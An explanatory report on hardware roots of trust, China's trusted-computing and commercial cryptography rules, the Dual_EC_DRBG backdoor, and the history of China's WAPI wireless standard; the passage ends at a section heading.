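# China's trusted-computing standards and the prospect of separate national roots of trust

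## What is a hardware root of trust, and why might a state want its own?

A hardware root of trust is the part of a computer that its other security checks depend on, usually a small security chip with secret keys inside it. Software can't reliably report its own condition, because an intruder who alters a program can also alter what it reports. Engineers therefore have the machine record and report what it runs using hardware that ordinary software cannot rewrite. A bank's server, for example, can then reject a computer whose report looks wrong.

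Most personal computers carry a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent built to a US-based industry body's specification. China's counterpart is the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). It now matters more whether the two systems can accept each other's reports, because some proposals for governing powerful AI would use the same method to verify the identity of AI chips.

The method needs four cryptographic tools:

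- A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same number.
- A key pair is two linked numbers, one private and one public, where nobody can feasibly work out the private one from the public one.
- A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the public key can check.
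- A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person, company or device.

Trusting a certificate requires trusting the key that signed it. That key may have its own certificate, signed with another key, but the chain has to end at a key that the checker has decided to accept without further proof.

### Measured boot

When a computer powers on, its processor first runs a small piece of code that the maker has fixed in place. That code loads a second program, the bootloader, which in turn loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next program and sends the hash to the security chip before handing over control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses this chain as its example. The order matters because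 the fixed code records the bootloader's hash before the bootloader runs, so an altered bootloader cannot keep itself out of the record.

The chip keeps the record in a platform configuration register, which holds a single hash-sized value. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the specification for the TPM, gives the update rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

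Here H is the hash function and || means writing one number after the other. Apart from a reset, which normally means restarting the machine, this is the only way to change the register, so software can add to the record but cannot erase or overwrite it.

In a toy version of the rule with two-digit numbers, H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits.

| | Clean start-up | Altered bootloader |
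|---|---|---|
| Register at power-on | 00 | 00 |
| Measurement of the bootloader | 42 | 43 |
| Register after the bootloader | 42 | 43 |
| Measurement of the kernel | 15 | 15 |
| Final register | 7 × 42 + 15 = 309, so **09** | 7 × 43 + 15 = 316, so **16** |

The kernel is the same in both columns, but the final values differ because the change in the bootloader carries through the later step. Under the toy rule, an intruder could hide this change. The bootloader measures the kernel, so the altered bootloader could send a false measurement of 08 instead of 15, which would bring the register back to 09. The scheme depends on using a real hash function, for which nobody knows a feasible way to find such a compensating number.

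One register can summarize a start-up sequence of any length, but it does not show the individual measurements. The machine therefore records them in an ordinary log outside the chip. A checker applies the update rule to each log entry in order and compares the result with the register's value. If someone has altered the log, the two will not match.

None of this stops a bad program from running. The specification allows a computer to enter any state, even an insecure one, as long as it reports that state accurately. The TPM is also passive, so other components have to send it the measurements.

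### Remote attestation

The register is of limited use to someone sitting at the machine, since whoever altered the bootloader may control the screen as well. It becomes useful when a distant computer asks for it. Attestation, the signed statement that comes back, works like this:

1. The checker sends a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip joins that number to a hash of the chosen registers and signs the result with an attestation key held inside the chip. In outline, reply = Sign(challenge || H(registers)). Because the challenge is new, nobody can pass off yesterday's healthy answer as today's.
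3. The checker verifies the signature, then follows the certificates upward from the attestation key until it reaches a root key already on its own list.
4. The checker compares the measurements with reference values, meaning the hashes of software known to be good. Manufacturers typically supply these.

Every TPM has an endorsement key, a key pair unique to that chip. The chip derives it from a secret seed, and the maker normally certifies it. If the chip used this key for every reply, anyone who collected the replies could link them to the same machine. The Trusted Computing Group therefore encourages owners to use separate attestation keys for separate purposes.

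To get a certificate for a new attestation key, the owner applies to a certificate authority. The authority encrypts a secret so that only the chip with the certified endorsement key can recover it, and ties the secret to the new key. The chip releases the secret only if the new key is loaded inside the chip. The authority signs the certificate once it receives the secret back.

The chip also prevents a user from writing a false report and having it signed. It begins every report it generates with a fixed marker, and it does not use an attestation key to sign any outside message that begins with that marker.

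One party can check the evidence and another can act on it. Birkholz and colleagues call them the verifier and the relying party. A verifier can take evidence in one vendor's format and issue a plain result in a common format. A relying party such as a bank then needs to trust only the verifier rather than dozens of chipmakers, although someone still has to decide which chipmakers the verifier accepts.

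### What the checker takes on faith

The TPM specification describes roots of trust as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A remote checker can confirm that a signature is valid, but not that the maker kept the keys safe or built the chip as described.

Some factories generate a device's keys outside the device and copy them in, so anyone with access to the process could keep a copy. Generating keys inside the chip removes that danger, but whoever holds the maker's signing key can still issue a certificate for a key that isn't in any chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that in either case an attacker can forge evidence. A short program could imitate a healthy machine, and its replies would pass all four steps.

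A chip can be flawed without any bad intent. In 2017 researchers found that the German chipmaker Infineon's code library, widely used in its TPMs, had generated key pairs so weak that an outsider could work out the private key from the public one. The certificates on those chips were genuine, and affected products had passed formal security evaluations.

Evaluation still has some value. Laboratories can test a chip against a published list of security requirements, such as the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), and the chip's certificate can state the level of assurance it reached. But the checker must also trust the laboratory, which, like the chip's maker, is based in a particular country.

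### The TPM and its standard

The American companies AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Group in 2003 to replace an alliance set up in 1999. The group is a non-profit based in Oregon, and it says more than a billion devices include its technologies. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) can be a separate chip on the motherboard or code that runs in a protected mode of the main processor.

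The TPM records measurements, signs reports, and generates random numbers and keys. It can also seal a secret, releasing it only when the registers hold the expected values. Microsoft's BitLocker uses sealing to protect disk-encryption keys, and Windows 11 requires a TPM.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted an earlier version of the specification as ISO/IEC 11889 in 2009, and the current generation, TPM 2.0, in 2015. The latest international edition still dates from 2015, but the industry group, the Trusted Computing Group, has kept revising its own text. Its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest.

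### Four layers at which national systems can differ

"A national root of trust" can mean several things, because two countries' systems can differ at any of four layers, and a difference at one layer does not require a difference at the others.

1. **Algorithms.** These are the methods for hashing, signing and encrypting. A checker without the right algorithm cannot read the reply, though a software update can usually supply it. The TPM specification leaves room for variety: a chip can keep parallel sets of registers, one for each hash function, and one of the specification's own examples pairs the American SHA-256 with China's SM3.
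2. **Command interface.** This covers the messages that pass between the operating system and the chip, and the format of the replies. A difference here means new drivers and translation work, which costs money but raises no question of trust.
3. **Certificate issuer.** This is the owner of the root key at which the certificate chain stops. Two chips can be identical in every technical respect and still fail each other's checks, because neither side has put the other's issuer on its list. No amount of engineering settles that. Someone has to decide to accept the foreign issuer.
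4. **Chip design and manufacture.** This concerns who drew the circuits, who made the chip and who loaded the keys. None of it is open to inspection through the signed reply; the checker has only the issuer's word.

The TPM already relies on organisations in several countries. The Trusted Computing Group, a consortium in Oregon, writes the interface, and the two quantum-resistant algorithms it added in March 2026 are standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The established chipmakers include Infineon, the Franco-Italian STMicroelectronics and Taiwan's Nuvoton. The TCM differs most plainly in its algorithms. Code of China's *GM/T 0011-2012 Trusted computing* (2012) refers to the Chinese SM2, SM3 and SM4. Like the TPM, the TCM has roots of trust for measurement, storage and reporting.

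### Why a state might want its own

The motive governments can state most openly is fear of a backdoor, a hidden way in for those who know of it. This fear is backed by one very well documented case, that of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which keys are made. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the method became a standard even though it was thousands of times slower than the alternatives and its output was measurably biased.

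The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It multiplies each by a secret number s, then derives its output from sQ and its next secret from sP. Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can take one output, recover sQ from it with a short search, and multiply by d to get sP, since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. They can then derive the next secret and predict everything the generator will produce from then on.

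The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied P and Q, and whoever chose them could have known d. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked the idea of producing Q in a safer way, and that he was not allowed to discuss it in public.

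NIST still published the standard in June 2006. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007, but NIST declined to withdraw the algorithm, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Three months later Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. NIST dropped the algorithm only after these disclosures.

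The international part of the story may trouble other governments most. In 2003 ISO had its own draft standard on random numbers, without Dual_EC_DRBG, and 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document, and it attached a 153-page replacement that contained the generator. ISO included the generator in its 2005 standard. ISO approval therefore did not guarantee that a standard was secure, and a suspicious government has reason not to rely on the TPM's status as ISO/IEC 11889 alone. Nothing comparable has come to light about the TPM. But outsiders could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because the algorithm was published, and a weakness built into a chip would be much harder to find. A state worried by this case has reason to want its own chips as well as its own algorithms.

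A state may also fear being cut off. In the early years of trusted computing, the Cambridge cryptographer Ross Anderson warned that whoever controlled its infrastructure would gain enormous power, and compared it to making everyone use the same bank. Anderson was thinking mostly of software companies, but his argument also applies to governments that can give those companies orders. A supplier can stop shipping chips or firmware updates. The operator of a checking service can remove an issuer from its list, and machines that depend on that issuer will start failing the check within hours. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have made this worry fairly plausible.

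A state may also have economic reasons to want its own standard. A national standard gives domestic firms a head start in selling chips and leverage in negotiating royalties on any patents that a standard makes unavoidable. Those sums are larger than the Trusted Computing Group's membership fees, which ran from $2,500 to $30,000 a year in 2020 and are probably not a motive.

A state may also want to control encryption at home. A security chip creates keys that its owner may be unable to extract and protects data that the police may be unable to read. A government that licenses encryption products, or wants a say in how well they protect its own secrets, will therefore care what is inside the chip. Democracies set rules for these chips too. Since 2007, the US Department of Defense has required a TPM in nearly every new computer it buys.

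Critics, especially foreign suppliers, suspect that the security argument often hides protectionism. Their case has some force, because nobody can prove that a chip has no backdoor. A government can therefore always cite the risk, and the resulting rules benefit its own firms. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair also weakens the case for national roots, because the NSA placed the weakness in its own country's national standard. A domestic root may keep foreign agencies out while leaving users exposed to their own government's agency. It also makes foreign customers depend on another country's root, which is the problem the state wanted to escape.

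A government can have more than one of these motives, and official statements seldom separate them. The scope of a rule is better evidence of which ones lie behind it. A government that fears only foreign algorithms can publish its own and let any manufacturer build them in. Reserving the market for domestic chipmakers makes sense as a security measure only if the government also fears how foreign chips are designed and made. That fear is much more plausible for a defence ministry's servers than for a household laptop.

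## What does Chinese law say about foreign encryption hardware?

China no longer has a general ban on foreign encryption hardware, and most buyers are free to use a foreign security chip. The ban began in 1999, and from 2007 the regulator reportedly applied it to TPM chips. However, operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, must use encryption products that have a Chinese certificate, and a chip needs Chinese algorithms to get one.

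These rules apply to "commercial cryptography", meaning encryption and authentication for information that is not a state secret. Chinese law has two other classes, core and ordinary cryptography, according to China Justice Observer's *China to Regulate Commercial Cryptography* (2023). Both protect state secrets under a separate regime.

### The 1999 ban and its "core function" exception

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its first regulations on commercial encryption in October 1999. *People's Republic of China* (Koops, 2013), an entry in a survey of the world's encryption laws, describes the restrictions. Only designated manufacturers could make encryption products, and they needed approval for each model. Nobody could distribute foreign products. Companies and individuals could use only approved products, which excluded any made abroad or that they had developed themselves. Foreign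 embassies and consulates were the only exception. Imports and exports needed a licence.

Read literally, the regulations covered almost every modern computer and phone. Forney (2000), in *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade*, reported that strict enforcement would have kept Microsoft from selling Windows 2000, which was due to launch in China in March 2000. Users had until 31 January 2000 to register their encryption software, but few companies did. *Business lobby gets China to soften software law*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that some Western firms said they would rather close their Chinese operations than hand over proprietary information.

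The agency in charge, later renamed the State Cryptography Administration, backed down in March 2000. It issued a circular limiting the regulations to specialised hardware and software for which encrypting and decoding are "core functions", which excluded mobile phones, Windows and web browsers. The agency also promised not to introduce key escrow, a system in which users deposit copies of their keys with a third party that could pass them to the government.

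The circular interpreted the regulations without amending them, so its scope was debatable. Koops thought it covered only products from before 2000 and everything newer seemed to need a licence. The regulator took a more lenient view. In December 2009 it published a catalogue of encryption imports that needed approval, which Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, describes as one of the main import rules of the period. Two months later, the regulator assured European companies that the "core function" test would stay, according to the European Chamber's *Meeting with Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA) Regarding Bulletin 18* (2010).

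### How the ban reached TPM chips

The test is awkward to apply to a TPM, because encryption is arguably the core function of this security chip but not of the laptop that contains it. According to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that keeps a database of trade restrictions, the regulator began to treat TPMs and smartcards as core encryption products in 2007, which barred foreign and foreign-invested companies from making or selling them in China. ECIPE cites no official decision for this, but a testing laboratory later gave a similar account.

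*Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (Li and Liu, 2015), presented at a conference in Washington, describes the system from the perspective of atsec China, an independent laboratory. The State Cryptography Administration kept a list of certified products, which then had 1,322 entries. A product with encryption as its core function had to be on the list before anyone could sell or use it, and Li and Liu gave the TPM chip as an example. They also said that nobody could lawfully sell or use foreign encryption products in China.

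To join the list, a chipmaker first needed a manufacturing permit, which required showing that it could design and produce a security product. The chip had to implement Chinese commercial algorithms and pass tests of its design and its random numbers. The maker submitted a security design report, then demonstrated the product to a panel of eight to ten experts. The process took around six months, and only the state's office could run the evaluation. ECIPE reports that, in practice, foreign-owned companies could not get certified even if they had incorporated in China.

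Li and Liu noted that even then the ban did not affect software or firmware products, so it probably did not cover a TPM that runs as code on the main processor. Foreign-invested companies and foreign residents could also apply for permits to use foreign-made encryption products, as The National Law Review explains.

In 2017 the State Council abolished the approvals required to make, sell and use encryption products. The State Cryptography Administration (2017) then repealed its rules on sales, on use, and on use by foreigners. Regulation shifted from the companies in the supply chain to the products. The 1999 regulations remained formally in effect until 2023, although a higher-ranking law took precedence over them in 2020. Covington's *China Enacts Encryption Law* (2019) noted that the regulator's head expected to update the older rules soon.

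### The rules now in force

The Cryptography Law took effect on 1 January 2020, and its text is available in English as China Daily's *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019). The State Council rewrote its old regulations to match, and the State Council's *商用密码管理条例* (2023), the revised commercial cryptography regulations, took effect on 1 July 2023. Neither text contains a general ban on foreign products. The main duties are these:

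| Rule | Who must comply | Products | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| General certification | Nobody; makers may apply | 22 types, including security chips | Recommends |
| Mandatory catalogue | Sellers and suppliers | Products the state lists because they affect national security, livelihoods or the public interest | Prohibits sale without a certificate |
| Import licensing | Importers | Four types of hardware | Licenses |
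| Critical infrastructure rules | Infrastructure operators | The commercial encryption they use | Prohibits uncertified products |
| National security review | Infrastructure operators | Purchases that may affect national security | Prohibits use without clearance |
| Multi-Level Protection Scheme | Network operators | Encryption suited to the system's grade | Requires more at higher grades |

Chinese law requires import licences only for encryption products that concern national security or the public interest, and it exempts mass consumer goods. The import list that three agencies published in December 2020 has four entries: encrypted phones, encrypted fax machines, cryptographic machines and cards, and hardware for virtual private networks. Inside Privacy's *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export* also covers the export list issued the same day, which required licences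 for security chips and cryptographic cards as separate entries. The agencies therefore treated security chips as their own category and left them off the import list, so a TPM does not appear to need an import licence.

For goods on the import list, the importer gives the Ministry of Commerce the contract, a technical description and proof of the end user and purpose. The ministry has 45 working days to decide whether to grant a licence. If customs officers suspect that an unlicensed shipment contains listed goods, they can hold it until the ministry rules.

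Certification is a bigger obstacle for a foreign chip. The *商用密码产品认证目录（第一批）* (2020), the first catalogue of products eligible for certification, has one entry for trusted-computing products such as the TCM and another for security chips in general. A note requires products to use algorithms that meet national requirements and lists Chinese ones, including SM2, SM3 and SM4. A standard TPM could hardly qualify under the trusted-computing entry, which requires the TCM's own interface. It might qualify as a security chip if it had the Chinese algorithms, since nothing in the catalogue excludes foreign manufacturers.

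Most buyers of encryption products do not need to check whether they are certified. Steptoe's *The New Chinese Encryption Regime* notes that companies need not buy certified products unless the Multi-Level Protection Scheme affects their choice.

Operators of critical information infrastructure do not have this freedom. The newest rules for them, the State Cryptography Administration's *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), took effect on 1 August 2025 and were co-signed by the internet regulator and the police ministry. Operators must use certified encryption products, and the state must have reviewed the algorithms, protocols and key-management methods. A new system that fails its encryption assessment cannot start operating. Operators must have systems already in service assessed at least once a year and fix any that fail, including those built before the rules existed.

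An operator that refuses to correct a violation risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan (about $14,000 to $140,000). Using a product that skipped or failed a required national security review can bring a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. Officials who inspect these systems may not tell an operator which brand or supplier to use. On paper, products qualify by algorithm and certificate, regardless of the maker's nationality. This fits a fear of foreign algorithms better than the old system did, because the old system excluded foreign manufacturers whatever algorithms they used.

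### The Multi-Level Protection Scheme

A second set of rules, the Ministry of Public Security's Multi-Level Protection Scheme, grades every information system in China from one to five by how much damage its failure would do. Failure of a grade-one system would harm only the rights of particular people or organisations. Failure at grade three would seriously harm public order or cause some harm to national security, and failure at grade five would cause exceptionally serious harm to national security.

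The scheme restricts foreign products at grade three. ECIPE describes a complete exclusion, under which these systems may contain only products from Chinese information-security companies, with Chinese intellectual property in the key components, and suppliers must disclose source code and encryption keys. It adds that banks, telecoms companies, hospitals and others have written the scheme's requirements into hundreds of tenders, many of which exclude foreign products.

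The scheme's 2007 *Administrative Measures for the Graded Protection of Information Security* support a narrower claim. Their tests of Chinese ownership and intellectual property apply to information-security products such as firewalls, not to every processor or operating system. But operators who use encryption to meet the scheme's requirements may not choose foreign encryption products, and they need approval even for imported equipment that contains an encryption function. The 2023 regulations contain no clause repealing those measures, although a nationality test is hard to reconcile with the newer certification system, which is open to any manufacturer.

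The regulations require network operators to use commercial encryption as the scheme specifies, and they leave the State Cryptography Administration to set the details for each grade. An operator that refuses to comply faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Systems at grade three and above face requirements similar to those for critical infrastructure, according to *企业数字化转型过程中涉及境外商用密码产品的合规之道*, a guide by Fu, Zhou and Tan of the Chinese law firm King & Wood Mallesons for companies that use foreign encryption products. Foreign products may fail to meet these requirements because of their algorithms.

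The scheme's 2019 standard, GB/T 22239-2019, brought in hardware roots of trust under the name "trusted verification". Its demands rise with the grade:

- **Grade one:** a device may use a root of trust to check its boot and system programs, and raise an alarm if someone has altered them.
- **Grade two:** the check extends to important settings and applications, and the device sends the results to a security management centre.
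- **Grade three:** the device also repeats the check at key points while applications run.
- **Grade four:** it does so at every stage of their execution.

The first two grades resemble the measured boot that a TPM supports. Grades three and four go further, because a record made at start-up cannot show whether a program changed afterward. The clause uses "may" (可) at every grade, and GB/T marks a recommended standard. The clause names no particular chip and does not require a Chinese one. But assessors measure systems against the standard, so an operator has a practical reason to include the feature.

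### Are foreign TPMs banned in China?

The claim is broadly right for separate TPM chips from 2007 to 2017. The 1999 regulations banned foreign encryption products, and both ECIPE and Li and Liu describe TPMs as subject to them. Even then, the claim did not hold for firmware TPMs or for foreign companies with a permit.

Chinese law currently treats foreign encryption hardware differently depending on the buyer. For a household, nothing in the Cryptography Law or the 2023 regulations prohibits a laptop with a foreign TPM, and the consumer exemption means it needs no import license. An ordinary company with low-grade systems is in much the same position. For systems at grade three and above, the 2007 measures and the algorithm requirements both count against a foreign chip. In critical infrastructure, a foreign TPM that protects data or identifies machines needs a certificate, which it cannot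 get without supporting Chinese algorithms.

The 2025 rules cover the encryption products that critical infrastructure "uses", but do not specify whether that includes a TPM soldered to the motherboard that nobody has switched on. This uncertainty affects many servers. The old "core function" test would not resolve it, because the result would depend on whether an assessor looked at the chip or the whole server.

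### Foreign objections and China's replies

Japan, the European Union and other members challenged the Cryptography Law at the World Trade Organization in November 2019, before it took effect. They argued that it broke the rules on technical barriers to trade, according to *經貿法訊* (2021), a trade-law newsletter from Taiwan's National Chengchi University.

The fullest industry case came from DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include AMD, Intel and Microsoft as well as Huawei and Lenovo. In March 2020, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) asked China to limit certification to products whose core function is encryption. Almost every modern device contains some encryption, so a wider rule could require testing for huge numbers of ordinary products. When the draft revised regulations appeared that August, DIGITALEUROPE (2020) objected that they contained no commitment to international standards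 and would in effect force companies to disclose extensive intellectual property. It wanted China to delete a reference to submitting source code for testing.

China conceded some of these points. The final regulations forbid officials to force the transfer of encryption technology. The draft, the State Cryptography Administration's *商用密码管理条例（修订草案征求意见稿）* (2020), did not include this ban. DIGITALEUROPE had also complained that the draft made certification compulsory for government systems and for every system at grade three or above. The final article on compulsory certification names only critical infrastructure, but the regulator can set requirements by grade and so could restore much of what was dropped. The final regulations do not contain the old "core function" limit.

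Article 31 of the law already forbids the authorities to make companies or testing bodies reveal source code or other proprietary information about their encryption, and the 2023 regulations repeat the ban. The ban does not cover the laboratories' own requests, so a laboratory can still ask a chipmaker for design details as a condition of testing, though it must keep them confidential. Whether that duty is enough depends on how much a foreign company trusts a laboratory that needs the Chinese regulator's approval to operate. Western evaluations can also involve confidential design documents, so the strongest form of the objection is about who sees them.

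DIGITALEUROPE proposed that China accept tests by accredited foreign laboratories, but the final regulations do not provide for this. Laboratories that issue official results need recognition from the State Cryptography Administration, so a TPM that has passed a security evaluation in Europe must be tested again to get a Chinese certificate.

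## What happened to WAPI, China's rival standard for wireless security?

WAPI was China's attempt to replace the security part of Wi-Fi with its own design. China announced in 2003 that WAPI would be compulsory, but postponed the rule indefinitely in April 2004, six weeks before the deadline. ISO members voted against making WAPI an international standard in 2006, and China withdrew a second proposal in 2011. In 2009 China began requiring phones with Wi-Fi to support WAPI as well, but few people have ever used it.

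WAPI stands for WLAN (wireless local area network) Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure. It protects radio links rather than computers, but like the TPM, it relies on certificates that one party must issue and another must accept.

### The flaw in early Wi-Fi encryption

Anyone within range can pick up a wireless signal, so the original Wi-Fi standard included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body based in the United States, publishes that standard as IEEE 802.11.

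In WEP, the sender and receiver share a key. For each packet, the sender joins the key to a short number, the initialisation vector, and feeds both into a cipher that produces a string of random-looking bits, the keystream. The sender combines the keystream with the message using XOR (written ⊕), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The receiver produces the same keystream and applies XOR again to recover the message.

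This is safe only if the sender never uses the same keystream twice. WEP's vector has 24 bits, which allows about 16.8 million values, and a busy network can use them all within a day. When a vector comes round again, an eavesdropper can XOR the two encrypted packets, and the keystream cancels out:

(message 1 ⊕ keystream) ⊕ (message 2 ⊕ keystream) = message 1 ⊕ message 2

Suppose two messages, 1010 and 0011, are encrypted with the same keystream, 0110. The encrypted packets are 1100 and 0101, and their XOR is 1001. An eavesdropper who guesses the first message can XOR it with 1001 to get the second, 0011. Guessing is often easy because many packets begin with predictable text.

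Other weaknesses exposed the key itself, which an attacker with a laptop and widely available software could often find in minutes. WEP also gave a device no way to check that an access point, the radio unit that connects it to the network, was genuine.

The IEEE spent more than three years on a replacement for WEP, 802.11i, which most people know as WPA2, and ratified it on 24 June 2004. WAPI was an earlier answer to the same problem. In *Chinese WAPI protocol?*, Eastlake (2006) wrote that to an outsider it looked like one of many academic proposals to fix WEP. This one appeared to have come from a university in Xi'an before local companies and then senior politicians took it up.

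### How WAPI works

One part of WAPI checks identities and agrees on keys, and another encrypts the traffic. The first part involves the user's device, the access point and an authentication server that both of them trust. The device and the access point each hold a certificate. Li, Ma and Moon, in *Security Analysis of the Authentication Modules of Chinese WLAN Standard*, set out the 2003 procedure:

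1. The access point tells the device to begin.
2. The device sends its certificate and the time of its request.
3. The access point adds its own certificate, signs the bundle and sends it to the server.
4. The server checks the signature and both certificates, then sends back a signed verdict for the access point and the device.
5. The device and the access point each choose a random number, encrypt it with the other's public key and send it. Both then compute the session key, r1 ⊕ r2.

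Certificates on both sides dealt with fake access points. But the device never signs anything in this version, and certificates are not secret, so an attacker could present another user's certificate and pass the server's check. Li and colleagues warned that the network might then charge the wrong person. They also found that an attacker could register a victim's public key under a different name. The access point would then share a key with the victim but attribute it to the attacker.

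A revised plan in March 2004 fixed these faults. The access point now had to sign its half of the key exchange, including the addresses of both parties, and the device had to answer with a code that proved it knew the key. Li and colleagues proved the new exchange secure in a standard mathematical model, provided the encryption was strong. Anyone who recorded the traffic and later stole both private keys could still decrypt it.

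WAPI encrypted traffic with SMS4, a block cipher, which scrambles data in blocks of fixed size. SMS4 has 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key and runs 32 rounds of scrambling on each block, according to Ellinger (2006), in *Ethernet*. In 2003 these details were not yet public, and China disclosed the cipher only to selected Chinese firms.

### How it compares with 802.11i

Five engineers at Intel, Broadcom, Atheros and Symbol Technologies wrote the most useful early comparison, *Comments on WAPI* (Chaplin, Qi and colleagues, 2005). They had an interest in the result, since all four companies sold Wi-Fi products. They called WAPI useful technology but listed many faults, some of which are included in the table.

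| | WAPI | 802.11i |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Certificates, which a server checks | A choice of methods, including certificates, SIM cards and passwords |
| Cipher | SMS4, secret until January 2006 | AES, a public American standard |
| Protection against altered data | A code that is unsafe for messages of varying length | A method with a published security proof |
| Recognising a network that uses it | No signal until a 2005 revision | Access points announce it |
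| Older WEP equipment | Removes WEP from the standard | Keeps WEP as an outdated option, with an upgrade path |
| Who could build it in early 2004 | Selected Chinese firms and their partners | Any manufacturer |

The difference in the first row mattered commercially because companies wanted to reuse their existing staff databases, mobile operators wanted to use SIM cards, and households had nobody to run a certificate server. China later added a password mode to WAPI.

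One of WAPI's security faults repeated a flaw in WEP, the protocol it was meant to replace. When devices connected directly to each other without an access point, they all used the same key and started their packet counters at the same value. Two devices could therefore encrypt different messages with the same keystream.

WAPI also had its own certificate format, although an international one, X.509, already existed. Chaplin and colleagues noted that the Chinese format did not support cross-certification, in which one authority vouches for another, or chains of more than two certificates. The format would have suited a single national system better than several systems that had to accept each other's certificates. China later made X.509 mandatory and its own format optional.

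A later version of WAPI let the device and the access point trust different servers. In *A Security Analysis of WAI*, Harkins (2010) doubted that this could be made safe, because no party trusted by both sides could confirm that they were describing the same connection. Harkins worked for Aruba Networks, an American maker of Wi-Fi equipment, but anyone can check his reasoning.

Harkins also found a serious weakness in WAPI's password mode. An attacker who records one connection can test password guesses offline. Each guess takes three runs of a hash-based function under WAPI, compared with 8,192 under 802.11i, so guessing is more than a thousand times faster against WAPI.

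Chinese officials said, correctly, that 802.11i had loopholes of its own. *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i*, by He and Mitchell, found that the standard protected the secrecy and integrity of data effectively but that attackers could still knock users off the network. In 2017 researchers in Belgium showed that replaying part of the 802.11i key exchange could make devices reuse a keystream, a flaw that software updates corrected. WAPI was clearly better than WEP, but none of these analyses suggests that it was more secure than 802.11i.

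### The mandate and the American response

In May 2003 China issued two wireless standards, GB 15629.11 and GB 15629.1102, which were to become compulsory on 1 December. According to the American technology industry's timeline in *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi* (Rollins, 2004), in November China moved the deadline to June 2004, and in December it published a list of Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers and exporters would have to work with.

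Ellinger puts the number of listed companies at 11, while Updegrove (2004), in *Breaking Down Trade Barriers*, puts it at 24. The arrangement resembled the 1999 encryption regulations, which allowed only designated firms to make encryption products. A foreign company could look for a partner on the list, but no listed company had to accept it, and the partner might well be a competitor. Chipmakers also feared having to share their designs.

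In March 2004 the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers, Wu Yi and Zeng Peiyan. They objected that no other country imposed a particular encryption standard on consumers, and that the WAPI rule would force foreign suppliers into joint ventures and technology transfers. Intel, Broadcom and Texas Instruments each said they would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May. Vice President Dick Cheney raised the matter with Chinese officials in April.

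On 21 April, after a day of trade talks in Washington, Wu Yi announced that China would postpone the requirement indefinitely. The US Trade Representative, Robert Zoellick, said China had promised "technology neutrality" in wireless standards, according to InternetNews' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline*.

Updegrove suspected that the chipmakers had more influence than the diplomats. China imported 85% of the chips for its wireless devices and already had many laptops with Intel's Wi-Fi hardware, so Chinese buyers would have suffered first if the suppliers had carried out their threat. His explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the talks were private and the two kinds of pressure came at the same time.

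### Did the mandate break trade rules?

The United States never brought a case over WAPI at the World Trade Organization (WTO), so no panel ruled on it. In *China's WAPI Policy* (2005), Cromer, then a law student, sets out how such a case might have gone.

Cromer's first argument rests on the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The agreement requires governments to base compulsory rules on international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Wi-Fi was already an ISO standard, and China's refusal to accept it made no legal difference. The complaining country would have to prove that Wi-Fi was secure enough.

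That would have been harder than Cromer suggests. On 1 June 2004, when the mandate was due to take effect, the ISO standard still used WEP for security. The IEEE did not ratify 802.11i until three weeks later, and ISO did not publish it until July 2006. China could reasonably have argued that the existing international standard was ineffective. Opponents would have replied that China could have joined the work on 802.11i, as the IEEE had invited it to do in December 2003.

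The second argument is stronger. WTO members must treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones. Selected Chinese firms received WAPI directly, while foreign firms had to negotiate with them for access. Even if China needed a different security method, it could have licensed that method to every manufacturer on the same terms. This avoidable unequal access would also have weakened a defence under the WTO's general exceptions, which do not allow arbitrary discrimination.

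China might also have invoked national security. Cromer thought this defence might succeed, since nobody had yet tested whether a government could be the sole judge of its own security needs. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a case between Ukraine and Russia, that it could not. A rule covering every café and household would have been hard to justify on security grounds.

American officials worded their claims carefully. The US Trade Representative's *2004 Report to Congress On China's WTO Compliance* listed wireless encryption among several industrial policies and said that some of them "stray dangerously close to conflict" with China's commitments.

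### The contest at ISO

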